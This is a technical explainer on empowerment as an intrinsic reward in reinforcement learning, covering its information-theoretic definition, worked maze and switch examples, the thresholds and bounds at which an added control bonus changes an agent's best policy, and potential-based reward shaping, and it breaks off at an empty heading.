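# Empowerment and task reward in reinforcement learning: when a bonus for control helps and when it distorts behaviour

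## What empowerment is and how it is added to a task reward

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent observes a little later. An agent whose actions make no perceptible difference has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure with animals and evolution in mind as much as machines. Reinforcement learning researchers later used it in two ways. Some train agents on empowerment alone, with no task. Others add it to the task reward as a bonus, hoping the agent will learn the task faster.

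### Reinforcement learning and sparse reward

The standard formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe in its usual form. At each step the agent is in some state (its position in a maze, say, together with whatever it carries) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less:

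$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return when $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 0.0001 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, defines the task and is used to measure performance. Learning from it is fairly easy when almost every action earns some reward, but much harder when the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Aubret and colleagues give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and collects keys and torches, and scores only on picking up an object or reaching an exit. Suppose a task gives a reward only after one exact sequence of 20 moves, with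 four possible moves at each step. An agent that acts at random will complete the sequence about once in a trillion attempts, and until it does, the reward gives it no basis for preferring one policy to another, which is known as the exploration problem.

A designer can fill the gap by hand, for instance by rewarding the agent for every step that brings it closer to the goal. Aubret and colleagues point out that this usually takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. In a maze it is close to circular, because a designer who can tell which steps lead closer already knows the shortest path. Researchers are therefore interested in a bonus, or intrinsic reward, that the learning system computes from its own experience without any knowledge of the task.

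### The definition

Empowerment comes from information theory, and the definition needs three quantities. The entropy of a variable $Y$, written $H(Y)$, is the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. The difference between them is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other on average:

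$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Mutual information depends on how often each value of $X$ occurs. If $X$ is the message sent down a noisy line and $Y$ is what is received, a sender who always transmits the same message conveys no information, however good the line is. Engineers therefore rate the line by its channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of message frequencies can achieve.

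Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's body and surroundings as such a line. The message is a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$, and the received signal is the agent's sensor reading $n$ steps later. When the agent can observe the whole state, the empowerment of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. The number $n$ is the horizon.

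That maximum describes what the agent could do from $s$, and the agent need never act in the way that attains it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introductory survey *Empowerment*, stress that the distribution that achieves the capacity differs from the one that governs the behaviour of an agent seeking empowerment. The formula above is also open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and looks only at the end. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop form, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. There too, the maximising policy is used only to score the state, not to predict behaviour.

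### Worked values

In a deterministic environment, the action determines the outcome, so $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach within its horizon. An agent in an open part of a maze that can reach eight cells has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment. In a dead end where it can only stay put or step back, it has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

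Variety in outcomes that comes only from chance does not add to empowerment. Suppose the agent stands at the entrance of a teleporter that sends it to one of eight rooms at random, whatever it does. The outcomes are as varied as in the open part of the maze, but the agent's action gives no information about which room it will reach, so its empowerment is zero.

A switch that works most of the time falls between these extremes. Suppose the agent can set a lamp to on or off, but one time in ten the lamp ends up in the opposite position. If the agent chooses on and off equally often, the lamp's position has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the agent's choice reduces this uncertainty to $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469$ bits. The switch therefore gives the agent about 0.53 bits of empowerment, so a 10% failure rate removes almost half of the agent's control.

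| Situation | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty left once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area, 8 reachable cells | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Dead end, 2 reachable cells | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Random teleporter, 8 exits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Switch that fails 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Only differences that the agent can perceive add to its empowerment. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent on an endless grid with a single box and computed the agent's empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, the value was 5.93 bits. If the agent could push the box and see where it went, the value rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because two paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places. If the agent could push the box but not see it, the value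 stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowered the value slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, by blocking some of the paths.

### The horizon

On the same grid without a box, an agent that can stay or move in four directions reaches $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps, which is 5 cells (2.32 bits) for one step, 13 cells (3.70 bits) for two and 61 cells (5.93 bits) for five. A longer horizon raises empowerment and also changes which states score well. Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a 10-by-10 walled maze. With a horizon of one step, the values ran from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls next to the agent. With ten steps, they ran from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the cells that scored best had a short average path to the rest of the maze.

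A horizon can also be too long. Once the agent can reach all 100 cells from any starting point, every cell scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent with unlimited power has no reason to prefer any state. Long horizons also require more computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and nearly ten million ten-step sequences, which is one reason large problems need approximations.

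The horizon determines which kinds of control count. A key to a door 30 steps away adds nothing to ten-step empowerment, so an agent guided by that measure has no reason to pick up the key.

### Potential and effective empowerment

Researchers use the word "empowerment" for two quantities that reward quite different behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls them potential and effective empowerment. In its example, potential empowerment rewards a hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there, with every trail still open, while effective empowerment rewards a hiker who starts at the peak and walks down whichever trail they choose.

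For example, a maze junction might have four corridors leading to four different rooms, with a horizon long enough to reach any room from the junction but too short to get from one room to another. The junction then has 2 bits of potential empowerment, which is empowerment in the original sense. An agent that receives potential empowerment as its reward at every step will walk to the junction and stay there, because going down any corridor would lower its reward.

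Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular policy achieves between its choices and later states. In current work the choice is usually a label, $z$, that the agent receives at random at the start and that selects one of a set of behaviours, or skills. The quantities are then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_{+} \mid S_0 = s), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s)$$

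Suppose there are four equally likely labels and the agent starts at the junction. A policy that takes a different corridor for each label has 2 bits of effective empowerment, because the room the agent reaches identifies the label. A policy that sends two of the labels down the same corridor has 1.5 bits. A policy that ignores the label has 0 bits, although the junction's potential empowerment is still 2 bits.

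In these formulas, $S_{+}$ is the state $k$ steps ahead, where $k$ is drawn at random with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ replaces the horizon in setting how far ahead this state tends to be. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average delay is 99 steps.

According to Ji and colleagues, most methods that learn skills by maximising mutual information maximise effective empowerment, even when the papers describing them call it simply "empowerment". A simpler measure, the mutual information between an agent's next action and its next state under its current policy, also differs from empowerment. Belikov (2026) shows in the tutorial *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that this measure can never exceed the state's empowerment. It can be much lower, as in a cell with four exits, where a policy that always goes left gives zero mutual information although the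 cell's empowerment is 2 bits.

The two kinds of empowerment bonus can interfere with a task in different ways. A bonus for potential empowerment rewards the agent for being at the junction, which the task may require it to leave. If the bonus is for effective empowerment, the agent is rewarded for making choices with distinguishable results, whether or not the task calls for any choice.

### Information gain and novelty

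People easily confuse empowerment with two other bonuses common in the literature, because all three can send an agent to unfamiliar places.

Information gain is the reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how the world works after an observation. The agent starts with a set of possible worlds and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as it observes. If the probabilities were $q$ before an observation and are $p$ after it, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give the reward as

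$$\sum_{Q} p(Q)\log_2\frac{p(Q)}{q(Q)}$$

with the sum running over the possible worlds $Q$.

A novelty bonus rewards rarely visited or poorly predicted states. In the simplest version, the agent counts its visits. One common formula, which Viteri and colleagues also analyse, gives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation the agent has made $N$ times before: 1 for the first occurrence, 0.71 for the second and 0.1 for the hundredth. Other versions replace the count with the error of a learned predictor, on the reasoning that unfamiliar things are hard to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) treats prediction-error bonuses and state-novelty bonuses as separate families. A screen of random static keeps producing a simple prediction-error bonus because the agent can never learn to predict it. The static gives no empowerment, since the agent cannot influence it, and no information gain once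 the agent knows that it is random.

When a bonus is combined with a task reward, the most important contrast is between information gain, which runs out once the agent has learned what there is to learn, and empowerment, which can continue indefinitely. If an agent considers two worlds equally likely and an observation settles which one is real, the probability of the true world rises from 0.5 to 1, so the information gain is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. Repeating the observation adds nothing. A switch that always works, however, gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment at every step for as long as the agent stays beside it.

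Expected information gain, like empowerment, is a mutual information. An observation that is right 90% of the time therefore has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits, the same as the empowerment of the switch that fails 10% of the time. Information gain concerns an unknown world that stays as it is, so the expected total gain from any number of observations cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. Empowerment instead treats the agent's own action as the unknown, and every step brings a new action.

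Viteri and colleagues built both into a single environment, a machine with an alarm that might ring one day and a display that responds to buttons. The agent's initial uncertainty about the alarm is 2 bits, so no policy's expected total information gain can exceed 2 bits, however long it runs. Empowerment is 1 bit at every tick when the display is active, so its total has no limit. Count-based novelty falls in between, because its total keeps growing while the bonus per step shrinks towards zero. The formula above gives a total of about 19 units over 100 repetitions of the same observation and about 199 over 10,000.

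### Adding the bonus to the task reward

The usual way to combine a bonus with a task is plain addition. The agent maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{bonus}}\right)\right]$$

where the bonus weight $\beta$ is zero or more. At $\beta = 0$ only the task remains. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that practitioners typically fix $\beta$ and tune it by hand, although the best value may vary between tasks, between stages of training and even between states.

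When the bonus is measured in bits, each bit counts as $\beta$ units of task reward, but the same $\beta$ can produce very different totals for different bonuses. An agent that never leaves the reliable switch gets one bit at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 100 bits when $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that equals 10 units of task reward. Answering the question about the two worlds adds at most 0.1 units at the same $\beta$, and only once.

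Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, warn that simply adding potential empowerment to the reward can keep the policy from leaving states where empowerment is high. Their bonus instead depends on the highest empowerment reached anywhere along a trajectory, so leaving a high-empowerment state does not reduce the bonus.

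### Why its proponents expect it to help

The first reason applies to any bonus. When the task reward is sparse, the agent has almost nothing to learn from, and a bonus at every step gives it a signal.

Garg and colleagues argue for rewarding empowerment because a state with many possible futures offers more to discover, and so deserves more exploration, than a state with few. In their example, picking up a key earns nothing by itself but lets the agent open a door to a new room. A novelty bonus would reward the key once, for being unfamiliar, whereas empowerment, with a long enough horizon, stays higher for as long as the agent holds it. Their empowerment estimates in simulated mazes fit this argument: they peak at corridor junctions, are low in dead ends and fall sharply at the entrances of random teleporters.

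Empowerment also penalises getting stuck. Klyubin and colleagues observe that once a predator has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect and empowerment drops to zero. An agent that values control therefore has a reason to stay alive and mobile without a separate penalty for death. Researchers who use empowerment to learn skills also hope to reuse those skills. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits such methods with behaviour that generalises better and adapts quickly to new tasks.

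Empowerment draws on a broader idea that control is useful for almost any purpose. Othello players found that mobility, the number of moves open to them, was a good guide to the strength of a position. Klyubin and colleagues saw the same pattern in the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and the money in a bank account, all of which increase the options available. Salge and colleagues developed the idea into the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment provides a task-independent motivation and produces behaviour "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". The maze gives the hypothesis some initial support, since the cells with high ten-step empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all others, and an agent that waits there is well placed to reach a goal that might appear anywhere. Researchers have since tested the hypothesis mathematically,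 with mixed results.

Salge and colleagues acknowledged an exception. An agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state in which it has little empowerment, such as treasure at a dead end. The same applies to any task that ends when the agent completes it, if the agent then has nothing left to control.

They were also more cautious about exploration than many later users of the measure. They held that empowerment identifies good states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond to its actions, and that it complements curiosity rather than replacing it. Empowerment gives an agent no reason to move if it already has plenty of control where it is, even if it knows little of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, add a difficulty for agents that are still learning. A region that the agent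 has barely explored can look noisy because its model of the region is poor. The agent will then estimate its empowerment there as low and stay away, even though a little experience might have revealed a great deal of control. Garg and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating empowerment before exploration begins, using a large body of earlier data that an agent starting from nothing does not have.

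## Mathematical results on when a control bonus changes the best policy

Adding a control bonus to the reward changes the problem the agent solves, and the best policy for the new problem may perform poorly on the task. In simple cases, we can calculate how large the bonus weight β must be for this to happen. The results below concern only the best policy for a given reward, not how quickly an agent learns it.

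### The junction example

Suppose an agent stands at a junction where it has $E$ bits of potential empowerment. At each step it can stay or enter a one-way corridor, where it has no control. The corridor leads to a goal that gives a task reward of $R$ and ends the episode. Reaching the goal takes $k$ steps, including the step that leaves the junction. At every step the agent also receives β times the empowerment of the state it arrives in.

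An agent that stays forever collects $\beta E$ at every step, for a discounted total of $\beta E/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that leaves at once collects nothing but $R$, which is worth $\gamma^{k-1}R$ at the start. Staying is therefore better when

$$\beta > \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}R}{E}$$

Waiting at the junction for $m$ steps and then leaving never beats both staying forever and leaving at once, because its return is a weighted average of theirs, with weight $1-\gamma^m$ on staying and $\gamma^m$ on leaving at once. So at the threshold the best policy switches abruptly from going straight to the goal to never going, and the task return drops to zero.

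With $R = 10$ and $E = 3$, the thresholds are:

| Steps to the goal | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.030 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.012 | 0.0030 |

A discount factor closer to 1 increases the value of an endless stream of small bonuses. The stream at the junction is worth 10 times the bonus for one step when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 times when $\gamma = 0.99$, while the agent still receives the goal reward $R$ only once. A more distant goal also lowers the threshold, because the agent discounts $R$ more heavily.

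For a given distance, the threshold is highest at $\gamma = 1 - 1/k$, which is 0.9 for a goal ten steps away. A longer horizon makes distortion likelier only above that point. Below it, a shorter horizon makes distortion likelier because the goal's reward is discounted so heavily. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a bonus weight of 0.0033 is enough to keep the agent at the junction.

Much of the trouble comes from the goal ending the episode. Suppose instead that the episode continues and the agent is back at the junction one step after collecting $R$. Leaving now costs it only $k$ steps of bonus, and the threshold rises to

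$$\beta > \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}R}{(1-\gamma^{k})\,E}$$

When the goal is one step away, the threshold is $R/E = 3.33$ for any discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is a hundred times the threshold in the original version.

A time limit produces a milder distortion if the agent can observe how much time remains. When β lies between the two thresholds, the best policy is to collect the bonus until exactly $k$ steps remain and then walk to the goal, so the agent completes the task as late as it can.

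Designers often penalise the agent for each step it takes, which counteracts the bonus. A penalty of $c$ per step raises the original threshold by $c\gamma^k/E$. With a penalty of 1, a goal one step away and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold rises from 0.033 to 0.36.

### A bound on the lost task return

Most environments have no such simple threshold, but a general bound limits how much task reward the bonus can cost. Suppose the bonus always lies between 0 and $B$ per step. For any policy $\pi$, let $T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted task return and $C(\pi)$ the expected discounted total of the bonus. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the task alone and $\pi_\beta$ the best policy for the sum. By definition, $\pi_\beta$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the sum:

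$$T(\pi_\beta) + \beta C(\pi_\beta) \;\ge\; T(\pi^*) + \beta C(\pi^*)$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$T(\pi^*) - T(\pi_\beta) \;\le\; \beta\,\big(C(\pi_\beta) - C(\pi^*)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\beta B}{1-\gamma}$$

The last step holds because the discounted total of the bonus is always between 0 and $B/(1-\gamma)$. If learning stops at a policy whose combined return is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum, the same argument gives a bound of $\beta B/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$.

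The junction example shows that no tighter bound holds in general, because at the threshold weight $\beta E/(1-\gamma)$ equals $\gamma^{k-1}R$, the task reward the agent loses by staying. The bound can also rule out distortion. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a goal one step away, the best policy at the junction can lose at most 3 units of task reward. Staying would lose 10, so it cannot be the best policy.

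For one-step empowerment, $B$ is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, since the choice of one action carries no more information than that. With nine actions, the limit is 3.17 bits, so at $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent loses at most 3.17 units. The bound grows with the length of the action sequences, and five steps with nine actions available at each could in principle give 15.8 bits.

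Entropy bonuses, which reward an agent for acting unpredictably, cause the same kind of error. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that they lead to a new best policy, which may not be best for the original reward.

### Bonuses that persist and bonuses that fade

The bound includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the agent might collect the bonus forever. It cannot collect information gain forever, because the expected total never exceeds its initial uncertainty. If that uncertainty is $H$ bits, $C(\pi)$ lies between 0 and $H$, and the expected loss of task return is at most $\beta H$, averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible. At $\beta = 0.1$, an agent with 2 bits to learn loses at most 0.2 units of task return on average, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

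In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) consider an agent that holds a probability distribution over possible dynamics and updates it after each transition. They prove that, as data accumulate and the distribution concentrates on the true dynamics, the information gain from another transition tends to zero. They also prove that the value of each state with the bonus included then converges to its value under the task reward alone.

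The proof assumes that the next state is a function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. Convergence can also be slow. When the agent models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a standard method for learning smooth functions, the rate is $n^{-1/(2+d/\nu)}$ after $n$ observations. Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\nu$ measures how smooth the dynamics are. With $\nu = 2$, a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as much data in two dimensions and ten million times as much in ten.

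Count-based bonuses also shrink. Once the agent has visited every state about 10,000 times, no later bonus exceeds 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the general bound limits the loss from that point on to 0.1 units.

An empowerment bonus does not tend to fade as the agent learns, because knowing exactly how a switch works does not reduce the control it gives. Caron and colleagues list empowerment among common bonuses, but their convergence proof does not cover it. They warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one.

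A designer can make any bonus fade by reducing its weight, β, during training. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a method by Behboudian and colleagues that lowers the weight step by step to zero. The best policy is then the same as under the task reward alone, but the bonus gives no guidance for the rest of training. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that novelty and prediction-error bonuses cannot sustain exploration because they vanish. An agent that has not found a sparse reward by the time its bonus runs out must keep searching without it.

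### A combined Bellman equation

In the junction example, the bonus is fixed for each state. The mathematics is harder when the bonus depends on the agent's own policy, because changing the policy then changes the reward. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) worked out this case in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*.

Their starting point is Bellman's equation, which underlies most of reinforcement learning. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. Bellman's equation relates it to the values of the states that may come next:

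$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. Leibfried and colleagues add a term for control:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\alpha R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\beta \log\frac{q(a \mid s', s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \gamma V^*(s')\right]\right]$$

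The weight α scales the task reward, and β scales the bonus as before. The new term is the inverse model, $q(a \mid s', s)$, which gives the probability that the agent took action $a$, given that the state went from $s$ to $s'$. The bonus compares this with $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of the action before the outcome is known. If the outcome identifies the action with certainty, $q$ is 1 and the bonus is large, unless the action was already almost certain. The bonus is zero when the outcome gives no information about the action, because $q$ then equals $\pi$.

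For example, with the switch that fails one time in ten, the agent chooses on or off with probability 0.5 each. When the switch works, the inverse model assigns probability 0.9 to the action the agent took, and the bonus is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. When the lamp does the opposite, the bonus is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The average bonus is $0.9 \times 0.85 - 0.1 \times 2.32 \approx 0.53$ bits, which is the empowerment of the switch.

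For a general policy, the average is the mutual information between the next action and the next state, which can be far below the state's empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues also define a second version, closer to the junction example. The agent first learns a policy for the bonus alone, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. It then learns a second policy from the task reward plus a fixed bonus, which is the control the first policy achieved in each state. Because this bonus is fixed, the ordinary Bellman equation applies.

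#### Solving the equation

The difficulty in the first version is that the correct inverse model depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the inverse model. Leibfried and colleagues solve for both by alternating, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that engineers use to compute channel capacity. Holding the values $V$ fixed, the computation repeats two steps:

$$q(a \mid s', s) \leftarrow \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} P(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

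$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log q(a \mid s', s) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}V(s')\right]\right)$$

The first step applies Bayes' rule, with $P$ giving the probabilities of the next state. The second favours actions that have a high reward, lead to valuable states and can be identified from the state that follows. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $M$ rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to $1/M$. An outer loop then updates $V$ and repeats the two steps.

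Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lead to different rooms, and the first is worth 1 unit more than the second, counting future rewards. The door can always be identified from the room, so $q$ is 1 for both, and the odds of taking the better door are $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1. The agent almost never takes the worse door at $\beta = 0.1$, but takes it 27% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 47% of the time at $\beta = 10$. It gives up task reward because a predictable choice conveys little information.

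Suppose the state has two buttons with the same effect, but one gives 1 unit more reward. Choosing between them gives the agent no control, so the inverse model only returns the policy's own probabilities. Each round of the alternation then multiplies the odds in favour of the better button by $e^{1/\beta}$, and the probability of pressing the other one goes to zero. With an entropy bonus instead, the agent would keep pressing both.

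#### Uniqueness, convergence and special cases

Leibfried and colleagues prove that, if the task reward is bounded, exactly one set of values satisfies the combined equation, though more than one policy may achieve those values. For a fixed policy and inverse model, the equation is an ordinary calculation of expected return, which has one solution. Each full update, including the maximisation, multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the unique solution of the combined equation.

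If the values start at zero, the error after $i$ updates is at most $\gamma^i \eta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\eta = \alpha \max|R| + \beta \log|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With nine actions, rewards of magnitude at most 2, $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, 177 updates are enough to bring the error below 0.01. This guarantee is for the combined objective, so it holds even when the policy that maximises that objective neglects the task.

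The general bound on lost task return still applies, because the argument works for a bonus that depends on the policy. The mutual information at any step lies between 0 and $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. With $\alpha = 1$, nine actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss is at most 44β. (The logarithms here are natural ones, as in the paper.)

Several known methods are special cases of the equation:

| Setting | Result |
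|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | Bellman's original equation |
| α = 0, β = 1 | One-step empowerment, added up over time |
| α = 0, β = 1, γ approaching 0 | One-step empowerment of the current state |
| $q$ fixed, with all actions equally likely | Task reward plus an entropy bonus, as in the soft actor-critic algorithm |

#### The grid worlds

Leibfried and colleagues solved the equation in two mazes of 16 by 16 cells to see how the weights affect the values. In the first maze, the goal is in the lower left and gives a reward of 2. The agent can move in eight directions or stay put, its moves always succeed, and $\gamma = 0.95$. With the bonus alone, values are highest in the upper right, where the agent can reach many other cells, and low near corners and dead ends. As α rises and β falls, the high values move towards the goal. With the task reward alone, the values depend on each cell's distance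 from the goal.

The second maze is closer to the junction example. Reaching the goal, in the upper right, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every step gives a reward of −1. The agent lands in the intended cell only 20% of the time and otherwise drifts a step horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The discount factor is 0.6, so the agent gives little weight to distant rewards. With the bonus alone, values are high in the middle of the two rooms and at the door between them, and low along the walls, in the corners and in a dead end. The goal also has a low value because reaching it ends the episode, so an agent with only the bonus would avoid the cell that the task requires it to reach.

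These maps of values do not measure how much task reward the agent loses at each setting, but they show that the conflict arises in an ordinary maze not designed to cause it. Leibfried and colleagues cite the same conflict as a reason their bonus did not always help in experiments with simulated robots.

### Potential-based shaping

One way of adding reward leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. It arose from a problem with hand-designed rewards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The rider rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point.

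In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step toward the goal then gives 2 and a step away gives −1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip, without limit. Subtracting 3 for every step away fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

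Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For every move from $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policies with the added reward are then exactly the best policies without it.

The proof consists of adding up $F$ along a path. Over the first $N$ steps, the discounted total is

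$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. When the episode goes on forever and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. All that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. As Klassen notes, near-best policies also remain near-best.

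Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward $F$ without the potential-based form can change the best policy in some environment. Suppose the agent can go from a state to an exit either directly or through a second state. Such an $F$ can give different totals on the two routes. Let the difference be $\Delta$. If the task reward is higher by $\Delta/2$ on the route where $F$ gives the lower total, that route is better for the task, but adding $F$ makes the other route better.

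The converse applies to all environments taken together, so in a particular environment other bonuses may still leave the best policy unchanged, as the junction bonus does when it is below its threshold.

#### Shaping the junction

To apply the theorem to the junction, let the potential be β times empowerment. The junction has potential $\beta E$, and the corridor and the goal have potential 0. An agent that stays receives a shaping reward of $\gamma\beta E - \beta E = -(1-\gamma)\beta E$ at each step, which adds up to $-\beta E$ after discounting. An agent that leaves receives $-\beta E$ immediately and no shaping reward after that. The two totals are equal, so only the task reward determines which policy is better.

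With $R = 10$, $E = 3$, $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, far above the threshold of 0.13, the returns are:

| | Stay forever | Leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 3.87 |
| With the plain bonus | 30 | 3.87 |
| With the shaped bonus | −3 | 0.87 |

The theorem can fail when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish if the episode stops after $N$ steps. In his example, one goal gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the goal with zero reward. His solution is to set the potential to zero at the state where the episode ends.

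This matters at the junction if a time limit can end the episode while the agent is still waiting there. Without discounting, an agent that stays until the limit keeps the junction's potential of $3\beta$, which is worth more than the goal when $\beta$ is above 3.33. Setting the potential to zero when time runs out removes this advantage, even though the junction keeps its normal potential at every earlier step.

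The theorem also requires the potential to be a function of the state, but an agent's estimate of its own empowerment changes as it learns. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends it to potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed, and proves that the potential-based form is still sufficient and necessary. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee. If the potential is bounded and only increases during training, the policy's task return eventually comes as close as desired to the best possible.

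Forbes and colleagues developed a method that converts most bonuses into a form that does not change the best policy, but they name empowerment as the main exception. Their proof requires a bonus that does not depend on future actions, so it does not cover effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent will do next.

#### What the agent gives up

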